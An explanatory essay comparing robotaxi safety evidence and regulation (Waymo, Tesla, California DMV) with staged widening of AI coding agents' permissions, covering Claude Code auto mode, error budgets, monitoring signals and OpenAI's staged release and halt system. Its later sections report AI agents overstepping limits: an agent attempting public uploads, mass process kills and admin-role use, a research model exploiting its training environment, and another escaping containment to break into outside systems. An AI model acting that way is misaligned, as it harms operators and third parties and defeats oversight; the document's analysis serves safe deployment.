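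Waymo approves a release when it judges that the car creates no unreasonable risk. That leaves more room for discretion than the shop's gate, which has a pass mark fixed in advance. Some discretion is unavoidable, because no single number measures the safety of a whole car. But the executives who exercise it also want to launch, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company check the safety argument.

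### Simulating what the driver prevented

To count the crashes that its safety drivers prevented, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Schwall and colleagues describe the steps:

1. They start from the car's position and speed at the moment the driver took over, feed the recorded sensor data to the same version of the software, and calculate where the car would have gone.
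2. They check whether that path overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it does, they replace the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people react to a likely collision, including how long they take to respond and how hard they can brake or swerve.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate how severe the impact would have been from its speed and angle, and from what the car hit.

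The third step is necessary because other people's behaviour depends on what the car does. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who has no intention of crossing, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. A replay of the software's slower path would show the car behind hitting it, although the driver behind would probably have braked.

Schwall and colleagues analyzed 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with a safety driver in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. They counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but the rest still changed the results considerably.

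| Type of contact | Happened | Simulated only |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly in turns | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Without the simulations, Waymo would have missed 29 of the 47 contacts and misjudged how its cars crash. In all 14 rear-end collisions that happened, another vehicle ran into the Waymo, which a safety driver can do little about. Safety drivers prevented almost all of the angled collisions, and in at least four of them the Waymo would have turned across the path of a car going straight. Of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag went off or would have, five occurred only in simulation.

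None of the 47 would have been expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and nearly all involved a mistake by another road user. Those judgements depend partly on Waymo's own models, which produce one reaction per situation. Real drivers vary, and a slightly slower driver could turn some of the near misses into crashes. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive.

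The driverless miles added little evidence about safety. Waymo's cars had one collision in 65,000 driverless miles, in September 2020. At the rate seen with safety drivers, counting simulated contacts, Waymo would have expected about half a contact over that distance, so one collision is neither reassuring nor alarming. When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, it must have relied mainly on the supervised miles, the simulations and its own judgement.

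### The driverless record since then

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, which the company calls rider-only miles. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crash rates with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The rates are per million miles and count every crash a Waymo was in, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
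|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The injury row corresponds to about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which fits what the 2020 paper found.

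Waymo did this analysis of its own product, and there are several objections to its benchmark.

The benchmark averages all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones and people in old cars without modern safety features. That is the right comparison for judging whether replacing today's drivers with Waymos would reduce injuries. It doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive driver in other research, but it says nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

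The result also depends on the city. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix, so the reductions are 90% and 71%. Part of this difference comes from an adjustment that gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, which tend to have more crashes. The adjustment is reasonable, but it affects the headline figure.

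Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting may vary between cities. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The serious-injury comparison shows a 95% drop without any such correction, so the correction doesn't account for most of the reduction.

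Last, the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and neither side's data includes much snow. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about how safely Waymo drives on them.

These objections could reduce the 82%, but they seem unlikely to erase it. The lowest figure for any of the five cities is 65%, in Los Angeles. Waymo takes its crash data from federally required reports, publishes the data for others to check, and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The data can't show a difference in deaths in either direction, because at the 2013 national rate human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles.

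The evidence available in 2020 looks much weaker by the same measure. Eight airbag events in about 6.2 million miles is a rate of 1.3 per million, close to Waymo's current benchmark of 1.32 for human drivers in Phoenix. The comparison is rough because the benchmark covers different years and a wider area, and eight events are so few that the true rate could easily be half or double. But it suggests that the 2019 software, without a person at the wheel, was about as safe as an average driver. Waymo had improved the software by the time it opened to the public, and its driverless rate in Phoenix is now 0.30. It removed the driver long before it could prove that its cars were safer than people, which is probably unavoidable for the first company to do so.

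### California's three stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing stage requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy trucks.

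Waymo's figures give a sense of how little 50,000 miles can prove. Human drivers on its benchmark have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so in 50,000 miles they would have:

3.77 × 0.05 ≈ 0.19

An average human driver would therefore usually complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and so would many bad robotaxis. A car that had injury crashes five times as often as human drivers would still have a 39% chance of doing so. The rule of three gives the injury rates that a clean record would rule out.

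| Clean miles | Injury crashes human drivers would have | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one stage) | 0.19 | 16 times the human rate |
| 100,000 (both stages) | 0.38 | 8 times the human rate |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | About the human rate |

SFCTA (2025), San Francisco's county transportation authority, similarly objected that the thresholds in the draft rules "do not offer even the barest assurance of public safety". A fleet of 100 cars each driving 25 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 20 days, and could complete both stages in less than two months. Traffic on the Bay Bridge alone covers more than 50,000 vehicle miles in one three-hour morning peak.

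The DMV kept the fixed mileage minimum for light vehicles, and Sidley notes that California will be the only state with one. The minimum should expose problems that happen every few thousand miles, such as cars getting stuck, and it prevents a company from going driverless with hardly any experience. But meeting it would show very little about injuries.

Companies must therefore rely mainly on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Inside Global Tech, a law blog, the safety case must cover at least 14 areas chosen by the DMV, which will judge its substance and may bring in outside experts. Federal regulators have only encouraged companies to submit safety assessments, and don't approve or comment on them.

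The DMV has to find that the car doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk" before it grants a deployment permit, but the rules don't define the term, so two officials could disagree about the same safety case. But a numerical limit would be hard to test before deployment, for the reasons above, and companies would aim for the number. Leaving the term undefined is defensible as long as the people reading the safety cases can challenge them.

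A permit also covers only the conditions the company described. Any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, requires a modified permit, more test miles and another review of the safety case.

The California DMV also stopped collecting reports of disengagements, the moments when a car leaves automated mode. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine and provide little information about safety. Companies will instead report driving-system failures when testing with a driver and stuck vehicles when testing without one.

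Dropping raw takeover counts makes sense because they are a poor measure. But the new reports may miss the takeovers that matter most, since they cover takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation of the system. A car that misjudges a gap and pulls out in front of another may be working as designed, and most of the contacts in Waymo's simulations seem to have been of that general kind. A better rule would have asked companies to simulate each safety-related takeover, as Waymo did, and report the contacts.

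### Tesla and Nuro

Tesla has moved faster than Waymo and published less. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Texas didn't require a state permit at the time. In January 2026 Tesla removed the monitor from only a few of its cars, and it appears to have later removed monitors across its Austin fleet.

Starting with a few cars is sensible, and it also allows a useful experiment. Cars with and without monitors drive the same streets in the same months, so comparing their crash rates would show a good deal about what the monitors were preventing. Outsiders could judge the result only if Tesla published the crashes and miles for each group.

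Instead, people have argued over rough estimates. Early in 2026, the news site Electrek counted 14 reported crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. That is about four times the rate at which Tesla estimates human drivers have minor collisions. The figure looks worse because nearly all of those miles had a monitor on board. But the mileage was itself an estimate, 14 crashes is a small sample, and robotaxi companies have to report minor bumps that human drivers often don't. Federal figures that Waymo cites suggest that at least 60% of crashes that damage only property go unreported. The estimate is a reason to ask Tesla for better data, but it doesn't prove that its cars are worse than human drivers.

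Injury crashes would be a fairer test, but they are rare, so the test would take many miles. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin would have about 2.6 injury crashes in 800,000 miles. Even if Tesla's cars had no injury crashes over that distance, the record would barely have been enough to show that they matched human drivers while a monitor was aboard, and it would have shown less about how they drive without one.

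Nuro, which makes driving software and also uses the coding agents mentioned earlier, has moved more slowly. In November 2026 it began driverless testing, the middle of California's stages, in which a company tests how its cars behave with nobody aboard to take over before it can offer a commercial service.

### Waymo's return to drivers on freeways

Waymo's record on city streets didn't prevent trouble when it widened its cars' permissions to a new type of road. The sequence ran as follows:

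- **November 2025:** Waymo starts offering freeway trips in Los Angeles, and expands onto freeways around San Francisco and Phoenix.
- **May 2026:** After its cars drive into active construction zones on 18 May, Waymo pauses freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami.
- **June 2026:** Waymo files a federal recall report that describes more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones.
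- **Late July 2026:** Freeway rides resume after software updates.
- **5 November 2026:** Three Waymo cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.
- **6 November 2026:** A Waymo tries to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.
- **11 November 2026:** The DMV bars Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway.

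The DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

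The restriction applies only to freeways. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. In effect, the DMV moved Waymo back one stage on freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that to get its permission back, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The DMV hasn't set a date for Waymo's return.

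Waymo described the episodes as largely isolated, while the DMV pointed to a pattern that earlier restrictions and fixes had failed to end. The DMV has the better argument. Waymo knew about the problem, updated the software, resumed service, and had the same kind of failure about three months later. That is fairly strong evidence that its tests of the fix didn't resemble the closures its cars later encountered.

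Injury statistics would not have caught this problem, because a car that drives into a work zone without hitting anyone adds safe miles to the record, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways anyway. A count of near misses, some of them filmed by other people, exposed it. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the wider difficulty that cars in 15 US cities keep meeting situations for which they have no script.

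The three cars near Burlingame also show why a fleet's miles aren't independent. Three human drivers who entered the same closure would have made separate mistakes, but three Waymos running the same software probably repeated a single mistake, and would have kept repeating it until someone intervened.

### Where the comparison with software agents holds

What this history shows about evidence applies well to software agents. An operator can also restore the human check for one kind of action while the rest continue without it, as happened on the freeways.

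Some things are even easier with agents than with cars. An operator can often rerun a refused command in a copy of the project, without having to model how other drivers would react. An agent can also usually wait an hour for an answer, but a car in traffic can't.

The comparison breaks down in four places, and all of them make the agent operator's decision harder.

Police reports and mileage estimates show roughly how often human drivers crash, so a robotaxi company can define "as safe as a person." Nobody keeps a similar count of how often developers break a live service or staff promise a customer the wrong delivery date. An operator can build a small benchmark, for example by grading a month of replies that people wrote without help, but it will cover only that operator's work.

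A single company is also answerable for a Waymo, since it writes the driving software, runs the fleet, employs the remote staff, holds the permit and files any recalls. With an agent, one company may train the model, another may build the product around it, and a third may own the website it acts on, while the user decides what to allow. The person who switches off the approval prompts often knows the least about how the model fails, and the model's maker can't see which accounts the agent will be able to reach.

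Waymo also answers to a regulator. The DMV acted five days after the second freeway incident, and Waymo can't resume until it has satisfied the department. In most fields, an operator needs no licence to let an agent send emails or deploy code, so nobody outside the company reviews the argument beforehand or can reverse the decision. The operator has to appoint its own reviewer with that power, preferably someone whose work doesn't depend on the launch.

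Finally, a car can usually stop somewhere safe, but an agent may not be able to. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave both copies unusable, and one that stops after paying for an order but before recording it may lead someone to pay again. Stopping an agent is safe only if someone has designed the task to allow it, with a backup or with changes that take effect all at once. Cruise's accident suggests testing the stop as carefully as the rest of the job.

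The shop could still copy one of Waymo's practices almost unchanged. Waymo adds each takeover to a library of situations and tests later software against that library. Each time someone at the shop refuses or corrects a draft reply, the shop can save the customer's message and the draft, then test every new version of the agent on that message.

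## Releasing the wider permission in stages and watching what happens

A robotaxi company has to expand one area at a time because each new city needs cars and maps. A software company can change a setting for every customer on the same day, so it gets the benefit of a small first release only if it chooses to make one. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented case of a company choosing to widen an agent's permissions in stages.

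### Auto mode's path from staff tool to default

Anthropic tried auto mode on its own staff first, and it is now the default for all the company's internal use of Claude Code. Anthropic describes three actions that the automated reviewer stopped. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic picked these examples because the reviewer worked, so they don't show how often it failed. The main advantage of releasing to staff first is that any failure would have hurt Anthropic itself.

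The public release of auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers due to follow within days. To guard against accidental use, Anthropic required developers to start Claude Code with a special option and then switch modes, and the desktop app kept auto mode off until an organisation enabled it. Anthropic also recommended using it in isolated environments.

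On 7 August, after outside red-teaming and the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through its API or a cloud platform, and Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. The late-October change for most Claude apps covered the same three plans, and Anthropic was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them. The Enterprise switch therefore seems to have fallen behind schedule.

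The wider permission was released in a sensible order, to staff first, then volunteers, then individuals and small teams, then large companies. But individual subscribers got a week's notice while large companies got months, even though the individuals have no administrator to study the change for them.

### What changes when a setting becomes the default

Until August, people used auto mode only if they had heard of it and chosen it, probably for jobs they thought suited it. A default also covers people who have never thought about permissions and projects that nobody considered when testing the mode. Evidence from the earlier users may not apply to these people and projects.

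The effect also depends on what a person did before.

| Earlier habit | What the default changes | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Read each request carefully | The reviewer decides instead | Possibly worse |
| Approved nearly everything | The reviewer decides instead | Probably better |
| Set Claude Code to skip all checks | At most a one-time question about switching | None, unless they accept |

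Users in the last row have the most to gain, but the new default affects them least because Anthropic, reasonably, leaves their own choices in place. So the August change did little by itself about the quarter of interactive sessions that start with checks off.

Anthropic shows users a notice about the change the first time the default starts one of their sessions in auto mode. In a terminal it appears once, at the top of the session, and in the VS Code editor it stays until the user dismisses it. Given how people treat permission prompts, many will miss it. They may keep writing loose requests such as "get this out today", expecting a chance to refuse the deployment later. People who turned auto mode on themselves are much less likely to make that mistake.

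Anthropic can reverse the release centrally by turning auto mode off on its servers, which makes new sessions start in Manual mode. An operator changing a default for its own staff should have the same kind of switch and test it before the release.

### What administrators can pin or forbid

A company's administrators can use managed settings to override the vendor's default, either by pinning one starting mode for everyone or by disabling auto mode completely. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls managed policy the only layer of control that a user can't unset, whereas an instruction in a project file is only a preference. Anthropic applies deny rules in every mode, including the one that skips all other checks. Administrators can also add to the list of actions that the reviewer must refuse even when a user asks for them.

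Companies that adopted auto mode early kept some decisions for people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of them, all satisfied customers featured on Anthropic's own blog. The healthcare technology company Garner Health gave auto mode to all 550 employees, but its platform engineering manager set his own reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, and one engineer checks Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A cloud engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. In each case, a person takes back control where a mistake would affect someone else or a live system.

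Later changes to the rules are also releases, and an operator can test them first. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) suggest running a new rule in shadow mode and listing every past case that it would newly allow, deny or send to a person, so that someone can review the list before the rule takes effect. When Anthropic's default rules began to allow pushes to a repository's main branch, such a list would have shown a company which of its past pushes would have gone straight to customers.

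### Serious harm in real sessions

Before the change, Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a severity scale from 0, a reversible change to a local file, to 10, irreversible harm to a whole company. Unrequested harm was more common with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

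Unlike the experiment with paid testers, this comparison covers people's own projects, where they had a reason to care. However, it has several weaknesses.

The percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions, 63 would contain serious harm. If they flagged 3,000 of the auto mode sessions, 72 would, and auto mode would look slightly worse overall. Auto mode would look worse whenever its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen, since Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Vorwerck, and a longer session has more to flag. But Claude also gets more done in a longer session, so a comparison per action might favour auto mode even more.

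Users also chose their own mode. Manual approval was the default at the time, so manual sessions included those of beginners and of careful people who had left auto mode because the work was dangerous. The Gusto engineer's riskiest sessions, for example, count as manual. This self-selection alone could produce a gap, even if the two checks were equally good.

Anthropic's sample also came from accounts that share their data for training, which probably include few companies with sensitive code. Anthropic used a model to do the grading and published no comparison with human graders. The model may have graded poorly in the case that matters most here, in which a user approved a harmful command without having requested it.

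Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it graded. The difference between 6.3% and 2.4% could easily be chance with 100 sessions in each group, but probably not with 500.

The result agrees with the tester study, and manual approval is probably the weaker check for most users, though how much weaker is still unclear. Anthropic could have tested this better during the release by giving the new default to a random half of the accounts on a plan and counting serious harm in all sessions from both halves, whichever mode people ended up using. If serious harm occurred in 1 manual session in 1,000 and auto mode halved that rate, about 47,000 sessions in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test would need somewhat more because one person's sessions resemble each other, but that isn't many for a product of this size.

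### What to watch, and what each signal means

After a release, an operator sees mostly indirect signs. Each of the usual ones can move for a good reason or a bad one.

| Signal | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the reviewer, per 1,000 actions | The agent attempts more harmful actions, or the rules block more harmless ones | The agent has improved, or the reviewer misses more |
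| Users overriding refusals | The reviewer is too strict, or users no longer read its reasons | Users agree with it, or have switched to a mode without it |
| Users interrupting the agent | It goes off course more often, or people watch more closely | It needs less correction, or nobody is watching |
| Further attempts after a refusal | The agent is looking for ways round its limits | It accepts refusals, or has found a route that nobody checks |
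| Severity of the worst incidents | The agent can reach more valuable systems | The limits work, or the worst cases are still undiscovered |
| Time to detection | The checks are falling behind | The checks have improved, or only obvious incidents come to light |

Refusals alone don't show that a reviewer is stopping dangerous actions. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a refusal, which Vorwerck cites as evidence that the reviewer is working. But Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% at launch. At that rate, a session in which the reviewer checks 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Gusto's reviewer could therefore have produced that 10% without stopping anything dangerous. To judge the reviewer, someone has to read samples of both the refusals and the approvals.

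Repeated attempts at a refused action deserve the closest attention because they help distinguish an agent that is working against its limits from one that made a mistake. They can also have a mundane cause. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) warn in *The CASE Framework* that refusals accumulating in an agent's working context can set off "retry storms", and they advise trimming them. Trimming is sensible, but an operator who does it should keep the full record elsewhere to preserve the evidence of persistence. Claude Code can export permission decisions and mode changes, and Soldani notes that every event includes the identifier of the prompt that led to it, so an investigator can reconstruct everything that followed from one instruction.

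The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more harm it can do. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. In that time, an agent at the online shop that sends 200 replies a day and gets 1 in 1,000 badly wrong would send about 14 harmful replies. If the shop noticed within a day of the first one, there would usually be only one.

Splitting that time into parts shows where the delay occurs. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a flaw in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person started checking 3 minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Nearly all the delay came after the person had started checking, so a faster alarm would have made little difference.

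### Error budgets

Watching is useful only if the results change what the agent may do. Engineers who run large websites have long used an error budget for this: they decide how many failures are acceptable in a period, and stop risky changes once they have had that many. Telukunta and colleagues extend it to agents' decisions. If the target is that a share *SLO* of decisions turns out right (the service-level objective) and the agent makes *N* decisions, the budget is:

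B = (1 − SLO) × N

Made-up facts, unauthorized actions, broken policies and overspending all use up the agent's error budget. The agent's autonomy can widen while plenty of the budget remains, shrinks towards human review as the budget runs down, and can't widen at all once nothing remains.

The shop's agent sends about 6,000 replies a month, so a 99.9% target gives it a monthly budget of six harmful replies. An agent whose true rate of harmful replies is half the limit would still use up the budget by chance in about one month in 12. An agent at twice the limit would use it up in 98% of months. That is a good result for such a simple rule, as long as the shop finds every error.

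The shop won't find every error, which is the main weakness of an error budget. If it reads a random 5% of the replies and the agent makes exactly six errors, there is a 73% chance that the sample contains none of them and the budget looks untouched. An operator that checks less therefore finds fewer errors, so its budget looks less used and it gives its agent more freedom. The shop can avoid this problem for delivery dates by having a program compare every reply with the order record. Promises of money are harder to check, so the shop needs a larger sample for those.

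A budget also counts a wrong date and a leaked address as one error each. Telukunta and colleagues handle severe events separately, with alerts that skip the usual levels of support staff and go straight to the accountable executive. The shop could also separate errors by severity, with a budget of six for wrong dates and zero for wrongly promised money. Its original gate required approval again after any harmful reply. An agent that only just met the claim of 1 harmful reply in 1,000 would trigger that gate about every five days.

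None of the three empirical studies in *The CASE Framework* tests whether budgets of this kind reduce harm. They cover past failures, existing tools and the maturity of companies' deployments. An unspent budget is also weak evidence for extending autonomy to a new kind of action, because it reflects only the agent's record on the old kind.

### When to bring a check back

Operators should choose the triggers before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to argue that an incident was a one-off. For the shop they might be:

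| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One customer sees another's details, or the agent promises money the shop doesn't owe | Stop the agent and remove its access the same hour |
| The budget for wrong dates runs out | Approval returns for delivery questions |
| The agent tries to get round a refusal | Pause the session until a person has read the whole record |
| Logging or checking stops for a day | Approval returns until it works again |
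| A harmful reply goes unnoticed for a week | Approval returns until the shop knows why its checks missed it |

Requiring approval again helps little if staff used to approve requests without reading them, and they may do so even more readily after months without practice. After a serious failure, it is therefore better to reduce the agent's access, by removing an account or making it read-only, and to use approval prompts for milder problems. The shop also needs enough staff to review the requests, because the time they used to spend on approvals will have gone to other work.

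OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused and then partly restored access to a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had given the model to some of its staff, who saw unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. During the pause, it turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access. The replay is modest evidence that the safeguards work, because the same incidents had shaped them. The pause caused little disruption because OpenAI had started with a small release.

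### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a more formal version of staged release for all the company's most capable models. A model moves through three stages, and before each move a safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments with no internet access | Containment and monitoring |
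| Use by staff | The internet, internal chat, source code and company systems | Alignment, automated classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, automated classifiers and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI relies on containment because it doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Permissions widen most when staff start using the model, which then leaves its isolated environment and can affect OpenAI's own systems. Before that, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, partly by replaying records of real work in Codex. Staff who use Codex normally have to keep Auto-review on. The most capable models also go through outside testing before public release.

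The company tightened these rules after an incident in July, when a research model escaped its containment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It now runs a central halt system for research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if Control Room fails. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher to write a stop function. The 35 seconds start with the decision, so the system would have shortened the September episode only if someone had decided to intervene sooner.

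OpenAI runs the reviews itself. An internal safety advisory group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outsider can refuse permission the way California's regulator can for robotaxis. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

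### Who answers for the decision

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action.

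These duties were due to apply from August 2026, the date Telukunta and colleagues still give, but Mohsenzadegan and colleagues point to a later regulation that changed the timetable. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would fall under the rule, but a coding agent or the shop's reply agent ordinarily wouldn't. For most permissions companies are now widening, Article 14 usefully describes good oversight but doesn't require it.

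Telukunta and colleagues argue that oversight under Article 14 is real only if people's capacity, multiplied by the help they get from tools such as automatic sorting, matches the range of things the agents may do at the busiest moment. Nobody has a unit for that range, so the condition can't be calculated as written, but the point about the busiest moment is sound. If each flagged reply takes 33 seconds to read, one person can handle 80 an hour but not 200.

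Singapore published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises companies to limit an agent's powers before release, decide at which points a person must approve, check over time that this approval still works, and train the people who use the agent. Checking that approval still works is an unusual requirement, since a company can satisfy most rules on oversight by appointing an overseer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) add ten principles in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), interruptibility and human oversight. They conclude that responsibility is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that none of these can make an agent safe alone.

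With responsibility spread so widely, each party can point to another. A fairer division follows what each can control. For auto mode it would look roughly like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model, the reviewer, the default and the central off switch | How often the reviewer fails, and whether the default suits people who never chose it |
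| The company using the agent | The pinned mode, the accounts and keys within reach, the logs | How much a missed action can damage, and how soon someone notices |
| The user | The request, and the choice of closer checking where the company allows it | What they asked for, and risky work they left unwatched |

The Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens". That is fair for an expert who knows when to leave auto mode, but less fair for a new subscriber who dismissed a notice. A vendor that sets the default makes a decision that users used to make, so it should publish the results, including the rate of serious harm per session for everyone it moved to the new default. Individual subscribers also have to do the company's part themselves by limiting which accounts their agent can reach.

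Soldani's questions for a company to settle before adopting such a tool include who is accountable when an agent acts. The shop can answer this by naming one person on the page that lists its triggers. That person should be able to withdraw the permission without asking anyone, and shouldn't be the developer who wanted the prompts removed.
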